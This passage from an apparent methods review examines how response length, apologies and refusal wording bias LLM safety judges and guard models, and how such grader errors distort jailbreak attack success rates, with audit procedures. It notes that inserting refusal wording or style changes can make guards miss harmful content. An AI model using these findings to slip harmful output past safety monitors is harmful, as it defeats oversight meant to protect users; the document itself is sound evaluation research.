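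In the first test, the right answer was always a tie. Each judge was given the original and altered responses in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The researchers altered responses by rewriting them at greater length or by adding a fake source, a closing offer of further help, or an opening apology. The table shows how often a judge chose the altered version as safer minus how often it chose the original, in percentage points.

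| Judge | Longer wording | Fake source | Offer of help | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +8 | −19 | +5 | +66 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1 | +2 | −1 | +48 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Command R | +8 | −48 | −4 | −49 |
| Mistral Large | −5 | −3 | 0 | +39 |
| Mistral 8x7B | −22 | −9 | +2 | +40 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 | −4 | −17 | +46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −12 | −16 | +10 | +67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −25 | −10 | −14 | +97 |
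| GPT-4o | −14 | −4 | 0 | +83 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −9 | −7 | +2 | +76 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest bias of any judge both against longer wording and toward apologies, so no single adjustment per hundred words could correct for both. Most judges were biased against responses with a fake source, although the source was meant to make them look more reliable.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, each judge compared responses from two different models. The researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed after they altered all of its responses. Longer wording changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points for every judge, and by about one point or not at all for most. By comparison, rerunning the judges on unchanged responses moved win rates by up to 0.6 points. The apology still shifted win rates by up to 15 points.

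The tests probably give different figures because a slight preference can decide the verdict when two responses are equally safe, but a real difference in safety usually outweighs it. The larger figures therefore show the direction of a judge's preference, and the smaller ones show how much it matters in practice. Neither can be converted directly into an attack success rate, because a judge may consistently call the longer of two harmful responses less safe, yet label both harmful when it sees them separately.

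Agreement with human annotators was a poor predictor of robustness. It ranged from 62% to 71% across the judges. Command R Plus had the lowest agreement but was the least sensitive to the four changes. The researchers also formed a jury from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Sonnet and Llama had opposite biases about response order. The jury's majority vote was generally less sensitive than the individual judges, but apologies and response order still affected it.

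This is good evidence that longer wording had only a small effect on these judges' comparisons. But the judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Command R's result may also reflect a preference for its own writing, since it produced the longer versions.

The experiment's rewrites used more words for the same content, so it did not test the accumulation formula, which concerns additional harmless content that can trigger false alarms of its own. A judge could be unaffected by wordier text and still raise more false alarms as harmless content is added. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that padding did not change a judge's scores, but their experiment covered only plain refusals.

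Other changes of wording can affect a grader's verdict more than length does. Eiras and colleagues found that changes of style can make judges miss more of the harmful responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guard models tend to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless.

### A parallel from machine translation

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to translation scores when a text gets longer but the added content has no errors. They studied quality estimators, which score a translation without comparing it to a reference version. They tested two trained estimators, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, and two methods that ask a Gemini model to find errors.

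The researchers took professionally edited translations from English into ten languages and treated them as free of errors. They used the first segment of each document, then the first two, and so on up to five. Each segment was one or two sentences long. Every added segment was correct, so a perfect estimator would have given the same score at every length.

| Estimator | Fall in score from one segment to five |
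|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini AutoMQM | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini as a judge | 1.8–8.5 |

The ranges cover the ten languages. On this 100-point scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20. MetricX's score therefore fell by the equivalent of one or two minor errors that the four added segments did not contain. It fell for 80% of the 472 documents.

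The experiment changed length directly, so the result is causal if the translations were free of errors. Even careful human translations contain occasional flaws, and longer texts will contain more of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the falls are too large for these flaws to explain. That seems right for the falls of eight points, but less certain for those below two.

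When the first segment contained a major error, MetricX's score changed less as the researchers added correct segments. A minor error made little difference to the length effect. If safety graders behave similarly, length would matter most for responses without an obvious harmful passage, including safe ones. This prediction is tentative because Gemini AutoMQM showed no consistent pattern.

A second experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text when two bilingual raters considered both translations equally good. On average, MetricX scored the shorter one higher 56.0% of the time for translations out of English and 51.7% for translations into English. The figures for CometKiwi were 50.4% and 60.4%. A figure of 50% would mean no bias toward either length. Results for individual languages ranged from 41.8% to 75.7%. This is much weaker evidence of a general bias than the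 first experiment, and it is consistent with the small effects that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found when meaning stayed the same.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trace the bias to training data in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Safety data could produce the same effect if most of its safe examples are short refusals, because the guard would then be trained on few long safe responses.

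One version of MetricX was trained to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors, and its prediction was then multiplied by the length to recover a total. This reduced the bias for texts of more than three segments. But a safety grader could not report only harm per unit of length, because averaging over a long response would dilute one dangerous paragraph and produce a low harm score.

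## How length-dependent errors distort comparisons between models

If a grader makes more mistakes on long responses and one model is much wordier than another, the grader's error rates differ between the two models, and part of the reported difference in harm comes from the grader's errors. The distortion is small when the models write at similar length.

### The expected attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a grader's errors affect the attack success rate (ASR). Let a be the share of a model's responses that really are harmful. Correctly flagged responses add TPR × a to the reported rate and false alarms add FPR × (1 − a), so

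expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The formula applies when each request gets one response, and TPR and FPR are the grader's averages for that particular model.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully half of the time (a = 0.5). The grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following results per 100 responses:

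| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 12 | 5 |
| Safe responses flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

Accuracy depends on the total number of grading mistakes, but the error in the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the difference between the number of false positives and the number of false negatives. A grader can therefore be equally accurate on two models and still produce ASRs that aren't comparable.

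### Two equally harmful models of different length

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses at any length. It wrongly flags 1% of short safe responses and 11% of long ones. A terse model keeps 90% of its safe responses short, so its FPR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. A verbose model keeps only 10% of them short, so its FPR is 10%. If both models have a true harmful rate of 10%, the expected ASRs are

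- terse model: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 10.8%
- verbose model: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 18.0%

The verbose model appears two-thirds more harmful, although the two models are equally harmful and the grader treats their responses the same way at any given length. Half of the verbose model's flagged responses are false alarms, compared with one in six of the terse model's.

A larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 500 requests per model, a gap of this size would already have a p-value of about 0.001. The ranking can also reverse. A verbose model with a true rate of 5% would have an expected ASR of 14%, still above the terse model's 10.8%. The verbose model would need a true rate of 1% to have the same expected ASR as the terse model.

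False alarms matter most when models rarely do harm, because the formula multiplies the FPR by 1 − a. If both models had a true rate of 1%, their expected ASRs would be 2.9% and 10.8%. Missed harmful responses matter more at high true rates. The 24-point drop in TPR that Eiras and colleagues found after a style change would lower the ASR by 2.4 points at a true rate of 10% and 12 points at 50%. If long disclaimers had a similar effect on a grader, a verbose model could look safer than it is.

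Repeated attempts magnify the problem. Many attacks query a model several times and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of the responses. If a model responds safely ten times and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 2% and 65% at an FPR of 10%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that evaluations with many attempts should account for the FPR for this reason.

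Beyer and colleagues also describe a real comparison whose result changed with the grader. In a 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated results from a published chart and compared them with the paper's human labels.

| | o1, unsafe (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unsafe (%) | p-value of difference |
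|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | 12.5 | 21.1 | 0.004 |
| Human labels | 8 | 10 | 0.38 |

The automated grader overstated the unsafe rate by 4.5 points for o1 and by 11.1 points for Claude. A grader's errors can therefore create most of an apparent safety gap between models. Length may not have caused these errors, since the two models' responses also differ in style.

### HarmBench's token limit

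*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, provided early evidence that output length affects the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues graded outputs by substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". Varying the number of tokens that models generated changed the ASR by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not used a common limit, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that those papers' ASRs were not comparable. They set the limit at 512 tokens "to allow the metric to converge".

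Under substring matching, the ASR can only fall or stay the same when the same responses are extended, because extra text may add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so a higher token limit extends the same text. The ASR levels off once most responses have either ended or matched a refusal phrase.

A lower ASR is not necessarily more accurate. If a model opens with "Sure, here is" and refuses 60 tokens later, a 50-token limit produces a false positive that a longer limit corrects. But if a model gives complete instructions and then adds "I cannot recommend trying this", the longer limit turns a correct verdict into a miss. Substring matching also fails when a model refuses first and then complies, because the opening refusal determines the verdict. On a set of such responses, the matching rule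 was right 45.2% of the time, while the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained was right 95.7% of the time.

Substring matching still produces misleading results in recent work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks that translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had an ASR of 96.0% under substring matching, but 2.7% under an LLM judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Substring matching counted those responses as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

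### A setting to standardise or a grading error

Mazeika and colleagues treat the number of generated tokens as a setting that every evaluation should share. Chouldechova and colleagues interpret the same finding differently. They describe the ASR as falling with output length and consider it plausible that the grader's error rates vary with length. If so, using the same token limit in every evaluation could leave the grader's errors in place.

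Both explanations can hold because the limit may affect the true harmful rate as well as the error rates. With a limit of T tokens, the formula becomes

expected ASR(T) = TPR(T) × a(T) + FPR(T) × (1 − a(T)).

For substring matching, changing error rates are the stronger explanation for a falling ASR. Adding text to a response doesn't remove harmful instructions that are already there, so a(T) should rise or stay the same. If the grader's error rates were constant and it flagged harmful responses more often than safe ones, the ASR would also rise or stay the same.

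The argument for standardising the token limit is stronger when the grader assesses content. A response may contain only a promise to help after 50 tokens and usable instructions after 500. An accurate grader would label the first version safe and the second harmful, and the attack success rate would rise because the responses had become more harmful. Two papers with different token limits would therefore be measuring different things, even with perfect graders.

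Beyer and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about what to hold constant. Some fix the number of tokens the model generates, and others fix the number the grader receives. Beyer and colleagues prefer to grade the full response, up to where the model ends its turn, because that is what a user would see.

### What each remedy repairs

Using the same generation limit across papers removes one arbitrary difference between them, but it doesn't make responses equally long. A refusal of 20 tokens and one of 400 both fit within a 512-token limit, so the terse and verbose models in the example above could keep the same misleading ASRs. The limit also cuts off any harmful material that would have come later, which favours models with long introductions.

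A short token limit is much harder to justify for reasoning models. A model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering would produce no answer within a 512-token limit. If the researchers remove the reasoning before grading, the grader receives an empty response. Substring matching would count this as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, while a content-based grader would probably label it safe. If they keep the reasoning, the grader judges unfinished reasoning instead of what the model would have told the user. In either case, the result depends partly on how long the model reasons.

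Studies set very different limits on how many tokens a model can generate. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) allows at most 512 new tokens in a study of seven models. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which tests reasoning models, allows 16,384, enough for most models to finish. It then removes the reasoning and gives HarmBench's classifier up to 1,024 tokens of the visible answer, so the evaluation can't detect harm in the reasoning or in the later part of a long answer.

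Grading the full response avoids both kinds of truncation, but it doesn't reduce a grader's tendency to make more mistakes on long text. It may lead to more of these mistakes, because the grader now receives the longest responses in full.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model. This addresses the bias directly, and a researcher who has reliable error rates can also correct the ASR by inverting the formula. But it doesn't make results comparable between a paper that stopped its models at 512 tokens and one that let them finish.

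It also requires human labels for every model. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. Suppose 90 of the 100 are safe. If the grader wrongly flags two of them, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 0.6% to 7.7%, and if it flags nine, from about 5.4% to 17.9%. The intervals overlap, so a check of this size could easily miss the difference in FPR that produced the false gap between the terse and verbose models, though it is more useful for finding gross failures.

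A second grader is cheaper than human labels, but it only reveals disagreement. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT grader on about 5.3 million responses from 25 models. The gap between the two graders' attack success rates differed by up to 24% across models. At least one grader must therefore have had model-specific errors or a different standard of harm, but without human labels the comparison can't show which. Two graders that both overreact to length could also agree and both be wrong.

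### High scores on a confounded test set

Developers usually justify a guard model by its results on a labelled test set. If length and harm are correlated in that set, a guard can do well without assessing the content. Imagine a test set of 100 harmful responses, 95 of them long, and 100 safe responses, 95 of them short refusals. One guard assesses content and is right 95% of the time on every kind of response. A second guard flags every long response and nothing else.

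The table compares them on this test set and then on a new model. The new model has a true harmful rate of 10%, and 95% of its harmful responses and 60% of its safe ones are long.

| | Content guard | Length guard |
|---|---|---|
| TPR on test set | 95% | 95% |
| FPR on test set | 5% | 5% |
| FPR on new model | 5% | 60% |
| Reported ASR for new model | 14.0% | 63.5% |

The test set can't distinguish the two guards by accuracy, TPR or FPR. They differ most clearly on the ten exceptions, the five short harmful responses and the five long safe ones. The length guard gets all ten wrong, while the content guard should get nine or ten right, but these ten responses are just 5% of the set. A real guard is likely to use both content and length, which makes the problem smaller and harder to notice.

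Training and test data often share the same flaw. Feng and colleagues point out that developers often use safety-trained LLMs, which tend to refuse harmful requests, to help build training data for guard models. They hypothesised that guards learn to treat refusal wording as evidence of safety, and tested nine models from six guard families by inserting such wording into harmful responses without changing the harmful content. The shortcut was widespread but varied in strength, and was generally stronger in the smaller models of a family. The experiment did not test the effect of length, but a guard could learn from short refusals to rely on brevity in the same way, which would raise its score on a test set built by the same method.

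A classifier can also do well in validation and worse elsewhere for reasons unrelated to length. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of its validation examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested it on balanced sets of harmful and safe responses to direct requests, and its accuracy was 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures exaggerate the drop, because human annotators labeled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so every safe response in the test was one that grader had misjudged. Still, the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that one validation score applies to both.

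### What to record about length

Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record for reproducing an ASR. It includes the model and tokenizer versions, the generation settings, and whether the model writes a separate reasoning response. It also includes the number of attempts, the grader's instructions and threshold, and the exact responses each grader assessed. They recommend reporting the grader's errors by attack or type of harm when samples are large enough.

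Small omissions from this record can matter. Nguyen and colleagues give a context length of 2,048 tokens for two of their models but no separate output limit for the main runs. If the prompt and the response share that context, an attack that adds twenty examples to the prompt leaves less room for the response than a plain request does. Scoring details can also change a verdict. The published StrongREJECT formula rescales the ratings for specificity and convincingness, so an answer rated 3 out of 5 on both gets a score of exactly 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this answer fails. It could pass without the rescaling, which is missing from the equation in the thesis behind their study. Nguyen and colleagues note that the scoring code still needs checking.

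To let readers judge the effect of length, a report should add some items to that record:

| Item | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Token limit, and the share of each model's responses that reached it | Whether truncation affected some models more than others |
| Length of the reasoning and of the visible answer, separately | Whether a model used up its limit before answering |
| The part of the response that the grader received | Whether the grader could have missed later material |
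| Median and spread of length, by model and risk label | Whether the models differ in length, and whether length tracks the labels |
| TPR and FPR by model and, with enough human labels, by length | Whether the grader's errors could explain the difference in ASR |

Averages for a whole model are not enough, because they mix refusals with full answers. Zhang and colleagues do better by reporting the number of refusals, their mean length and their mean harm score for each of three training methods. The range of lengths also matters. The refusals in their study were 6 to 95 words long, so we can infer little from the results about how the same grader would treat a 400-word refusal.

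Researchers should also save the complete responses, not just the part they graded. They can then cut the same responses at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, grade each version, and report whether the models' ranking changes.

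## Testing an evaluation for length confounding

An auditor has to find out how well length alone predicts a dataset's risk labels, and whether the grader's verdicts change with length when the content stays the same. Either problem can exist without the other. The checks that take the least work come first because they use existing lengths and labels. Later checks need human labels, new gradings or retraining.

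### Choosing a unit and plotting lengths

The unit of length should match the way length could affect the result. Tokens suit generation limits and streaming detectors, but the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a model. Words are easy to interpret but hard to count in languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai. Characters are best for checking truncation if the grader's input has a character limit. For conversations, the number of turns may matter more than tokens, words or characters.

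A single study may need several units of length. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues stopped responses after 100 tokens, reported their length in words and cut some graders' input at 3,000 or 4,000 characters. A 100-token response is usually a few hundred characters, so only the generation limit could have had an effect.

The auditor should then plot the lengths of harmful and safe responses on the same axes, preferably on a logarithmic scale, and repeat the plot for each model and source. A spike at the token limit suggests truncation. If harmful responses cluster at middling lengths, a simple test of whether longer responses are more harmful is likely to miss the link between length and harm.

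The plot also shows the lengths at which the two labels overlap. If a dataset has no safe responses above 500 words, no analysis of it can show how often the grader wrongly flags safe responses that long. The plot can't show why the lengths differ, since correct labels, refusals and pooled sources can all produce the same plot.

The following set of 1,000 responses will serve as an example.

| Length | Responses | Harmful | Safe | Share harmful |
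|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Medium | 300 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Long | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 235 | 765 | 23.5% |

### The length-only baseline

The set contains 235 × 765 = 179,775 pairs of one harmful and one safe response. If the only available information is the length bin, the pairs fall into three groups:

- The harmful response is in a longer bin in 90 × 475 + 120 × (475 + 210) = 124,950 pairs. Each counts as 1.
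- Both responses are in the same bin in 25 × 475 + 90 × 210 + 120 × 80 = 40,375 pairs. Each is a tie and counts as 0.5.
- The harmful response is in a shorter bin in the remaining 14,450 pairs. Each counts as 0.

The baseline is therefore

AUROC = (124,950 + 0.5 × 40,375) / 179,775 = 0.81.

A rule that flags every medium or long response would catch 89% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 38% of the safe ones.

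The bins are coarse, so the figure is approximate. With exact word counts, the baseline could range from 0.70, if the safe response is longer in every tied pair, to 0.92, if the harmful response is longer in all of them. An auditor who has the exact counts should use them.

A grader's AUROC of 0.90 on this set is less impressive compared with the length-bin baseline of 0.81 than with the chance level of 0.50. The auditor can check what the grader adds by recalculating its AUROC on only the 40,375 pairs in which both responses fall in the same bin, since the length bin can't distinguish them. A result near 0.50 would mean that the grader used little besides length, while a result of 0.90 would be good evidence that it responds to something else. Matching the number of harmful and safe responses within each bin would also lower the baseline for the whole set to 0.50.

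Real baselines can be much higher. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that turn count alone has an AUROC of 1.0 on 1,800 sessions from CoSafe, a dataset of conversations, because every harmful session has three turns and every harmless one has one. Two simple risk detectors also scored 1.0, but this is not evidence that they recognise risk, because counting turns does just as well. The paper recommends reporting this baseline alongside the main results. It also recommends setting a length threshold that catches 90% of harmful sessions and reporting how many harmless ones exceed it. In this case, none do.

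Other simple features are worth checking in the same way because they may track length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, for one model's answers to mathematics problems, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After the researchers removed the part of the count that could be predicted from length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Counts of disclaimers or warnings in safety data could behave similarly, since a longer response has more room for both.

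In the same paper, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which is a reason to recalculate the baseline for every dataset.

A high baseline shows that the dataset can't distinguish a good grader from one that follows length, but it doesn't show that any particular grader follows length. A low baseline doesn't rule out length bias either, because a grader may have learned it from other data.

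### Error rates at each length

The next step requires labels that are more trustworthy than the grader's, usually from several human annotators. The auditor compares the grader's verdicts with these labels and calculates the TPR and FPR in each length bin. Suppose a grader gives these results on the 1,000 responses:

| Length | Harmful responses flagged | TPR | Safe responses flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
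| Short | 15 of 25 | 60% | 10 of 475 | 2% |
| Medium | 72 of 90 | 80% | 21 of 210 | 10% |
| Long | 114 of 120 | 95% | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| All | 201 of 235 | 86% | 55 of 765 | 7% |

The grader misses 40% of the short harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the long safe ones, even though it labels 91% of all responses correctly and its overall TPR and FPR look respectable. The differences between short and long responses are too large to be sampling error. The 95% interval for the TPR is about 41–77% for short responses and 90–98% for long ones, and for the FPR it is about 1–4% for short responses and 21–41% for long ones.

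Harmful and safe responses should share the same length bins. *TRACE* divides each label's responses into fifths separately, which keeps the groups equal in size, but the longest fifth of the harmful responses may cover different lengths from the longest fifth of the safe ones.

A table like this shows that errors vary with length, which is enough to cast doubt on a comparison between a terse model and a verbose one. It doesn't show that length causes the errors, because the long safe responses may also be on harder subjects. That explanation would be less likely if errors still varied with length among responses on the same subject.

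The result also depends on the human labels. If annotators tend to call long responses harmful, a grader with the same tendency will appear accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a related warning from Santilli and colleagues (2025) that AUROC is distorted when both the score and the correctness labels depend on length. A partial safeguard is to show a second group of annotators only the most harmful passage found in each response, so that they label it without seeing the response's full length.

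### Accuracy when the shorter answer is right

For judges that choose between two answers, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias as accuracy when the longer answer is right minus accuracy when the shorter one is right. The judges in the study compared answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, all four judges were more accurate when the longer answer was right, by 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama-3.2-90B, 19.3 for Phi-4-multimodal and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

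A difference of zero does not show that a judge is good, because a judge that chose at random would also score zero. The measure can also mislead if the pairs in which the shorter answer is right are harder to judge.

The study examined how judges' accuracy varied with informativeness, a property related to length. An answer is more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as facts or context. GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of pairs when the more informative answer was correct, but in only 26.3% when the less informative one was. The second kind made up 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%. When the researchers sampled the pairs so that both kinds were equally common, the judges' accuracy fell from more than 65% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

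The judges had not changed. The average of 85.3% and 26.3% is 55.8%, so the new mix of pairs is enough to explain GPT-4o's drop.

The researchers then tested how much of the informativeness effect was due to length. They had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its own content, and kept only pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Some of the fall may come from dropping the other pairs. Most of the gap remained, though, so a dataset with balanced lengths can still reward a judge for preferring answers that look informative.

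The measure also works for graders that label one response at a time. In the 1,000-response example, length is a good guide for the 120 long harmful responses and the 475 short safe ones, and the hypothetical grader labels 97% of them correctly. Length is misleading for the 25 short harmful responses and the 80 long safe ones, and the grader labels only 68% of those correctly. The gap is 30 points, but the misleading cases are too few to lower the overall accuracy much.

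### Refusals and compliant answers separately

Short refusals can account for much of a length-only baseline, so the auditor should repeat the calculations without them. Suppose that some of the 1,000 requests were benign and that 500 of the responses are refusals, all of them safe. Of these refusals, 440 are short, 50 are medium and 10 are long. The other 500 responses are compliant answers:

| Length | Harmful | Safe | Share harmful |
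|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 35 | 42% |
| Medium | 90 | 160 | 36% |
| Long | 120 | 70 | 63% |

Among these answers, the length-only AUROC is 0.62, down from 0.81 for the full set. More than half of the baseline's advantage over chance therefore came from the refusals. The rest might reflect additional harmful detail in the long answers, or differences between topics or sources, but this split doesn't separate those explanations.

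Since all the refusals are safe, AUROC is undefined for them. The auditor can instead compare the FPR for short and long refusals, or check whether the average severity score changes with length.

Zhang and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind on 998 refusals that were 6 to 95 words long. The refusals came from three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on different examples of how to respond to harmful requests. A grader based on GPT-4o had first separated the refusals from the compliant answers.

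| Training examples | Refusals | Mean words | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 315 | 17.0 | 1.09 |
| Responses from an instruction-tuned model | 331 | 25.7 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 352 | 70.5 | 1.09 |

Differences between the three groups explain little of the 0.208 correlation between length and harm score, because the group with by far the longest refusals had the same rounded mean score as the group with the shortest. Most of the correlation must therefore arise within the groups, possibly because some of the longer responses classed as refusals also contained a little of what the user had asked for.

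The concern behind the audit was that this judge might rate wordier refusals as safer. Neither these results nor the judge's identical scores for terse and padded refusals show any sign of that.

Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not vary length independently in the 998 refusals, so the correlation can't rule out stylistic bias in general. The 100-token limit narrows the conclusion further. The explanations used for training averaged 117 words, so the limit probably cut many of that model's refusals short.

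An audit that splits responses this way also depends on correct refusal labels. If a grader mislabels a long harmful answer as a refusal because it opens politely, the answer is left out of the compliant group and makes long refusals look more harmful. Human annotators should check the refusal labels on a sample of responses, including some of the longest.

### Changing length and regrading

To test whether length itself affects a verdict, the auditor has to change the length of a response, keep its content fixed and grade it again. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes instructions for doing this with pairs of answers. GPT-4o expands the worse answer in each pair by about 50%, using redundant phrasing, examples that restate existing points and elaborations of existing claims, but it must not add new facts or conclusions. The better answer stays unchanged.

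Padding only the worse of two answers should lower the accuracy of a judge that favours long answers, but it would make a judge that favours short answers look more accurate. A safety audit should therefore pad both harmful and safe responses. A length bias may then appear as a change in the true positive rate, the false positive rate or both.

For safety grading, the rewriting instructions should also forbid new examples, steps and quantities, and people should compare each rewrite with the original. An elaboration or a restated example can make dangerous instructions easier to follow, in which case a higher risk score would be correct. Warnings and disclaimers should be tested separately because they can change how careful a response sounds. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiments, an apology had a much larger effect than longer wording did.

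An unchanged verdict could also mean that the grader barely reacts to anything. *Judging the Judges* (2026) addresses this with two kinds of pair. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer answer is mostly filler, so a good judge should call a tie or slightly favour the shorter one. In the truncation pairs, the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should choose it. A judge that followed only length would prefer the longer answer in both cases. Claude came closest to the ideal, with a slight preference for the shorter answer in the expansion pairs (−0.12) and 96% accuracy on the truncation pairs.

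A safety audit could include a similar control by replacing the essential steps of a harmful answer with harmless text of the same length. The risk score should fall. If it doesn't, a score that stays the same when padding is added is not evidence that the grader is reliable.

Detecting a small effect requires many responses. Suppose the auditor pads 200 harmful responses, and 12 verdicts change from harmful to safe while 4 change from safe to harmful. The TPR falls by 4 percentage points, but only the 16 changed verdicts are evidence of the effect's direction. An exact test on them gives a p-value of 0.08, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The auditor should also regrade unchanged responses, since a grader's verdicts can vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their classifications on the same responses, the results varied by about one percentage point.

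This test gives the best evidence of length bias in the strict sense, but only for the kinds of padding and the grader that the auditor tested. It doesn't show how much of the link between length and risk labels in the original dataset is due to the grader.

### Leaving out a source

A trained guard may also have learned which lengths are typical of harmful and safe items in its training sources. To test for this, researchers can train the guard without one source and then test it on that source. A random train-test split is not enough, because both parts contain the same sources.

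Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random splits with tests on held-out datasets for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary emails. A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and a pooled AUROC of 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. Across four language models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

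The results for individual datasets varied much more. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% on benign Enron emails, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on the Safeguard dataset. The language model also mattered. With InjecAgent left out of training, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, while one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. An average drop is therefore a poor predictor of how a classifier will perform on a new source.

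A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. But single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop in labelling accuracy, which also occurred on most of the mixed datasets.

Fomin's experiment used prompts rather than responses and did not isolate length. Length is one of many features that could identify a source, along with formatting, topic and vocabulary. Pooled AUROC may also have dropped partly because it combines scores from classifiers trained on different data, whose scales may not match. The result is strong evidence that random splits can overstate performance, but weak evidence about how much length contributes.

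An auditor can check whether a length pattern holds across sources by fitting the length-only baseline on all sources but one and testing it on the remaining one. If its AUROC is 0.81 under a random split but falls to 0.50 on new sources, the pattern was specific to the original collection. If a guard's performance drops most on sources where the usual link between length and harm is weak or reversed, length becomes a more likely explanation for the drop.

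Removing a single shortcut may not help much. When Fomin disabled 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. A guard retrained on data with balanced lengths could likewise start to rely on refusal wording. The left-out sources also need to be built differently from the training sources. Two datasets built with the same prompts and refusal templates may share the same length pattern, and a guard could then pass the test by relying on length.

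If the auditor can't retrain a ready-made guard, the closest substitute is to test it on a source collected after its release. Even an LLM judge that nobody has trained on risk labels needs to be tested on a new source if its developers used the old ones to adjust its instructions or threshold.

### Testing a correlation threshold

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, only one of which had tested for length bias. It proposes a single-number test for medical judges. The test correlates a judge's scores with response length on "quality-controlled samples", and the judge passes if r is below 0.2. Below that threshold, length accounts for less than 4% of the variance in scores (0.2² = 0.04).

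Li and colleagues describe the threshold as a starting point that still needs validation on clinical tasks. They also say that nobody should deploy a judge that fails the test, which is a strong recommendation to base on an unvalidated threshold.

A correlation of 0.2 can hide a large difference in error rates. Suppose half of a set of safe responses are short and half are long, and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. The correlation between length and verdict is only 0.18, because the grader flags few responses of either length, so the grader passes. Yet the difference in FPR is big enough to make a verbose model look much more harmful than a terse one.

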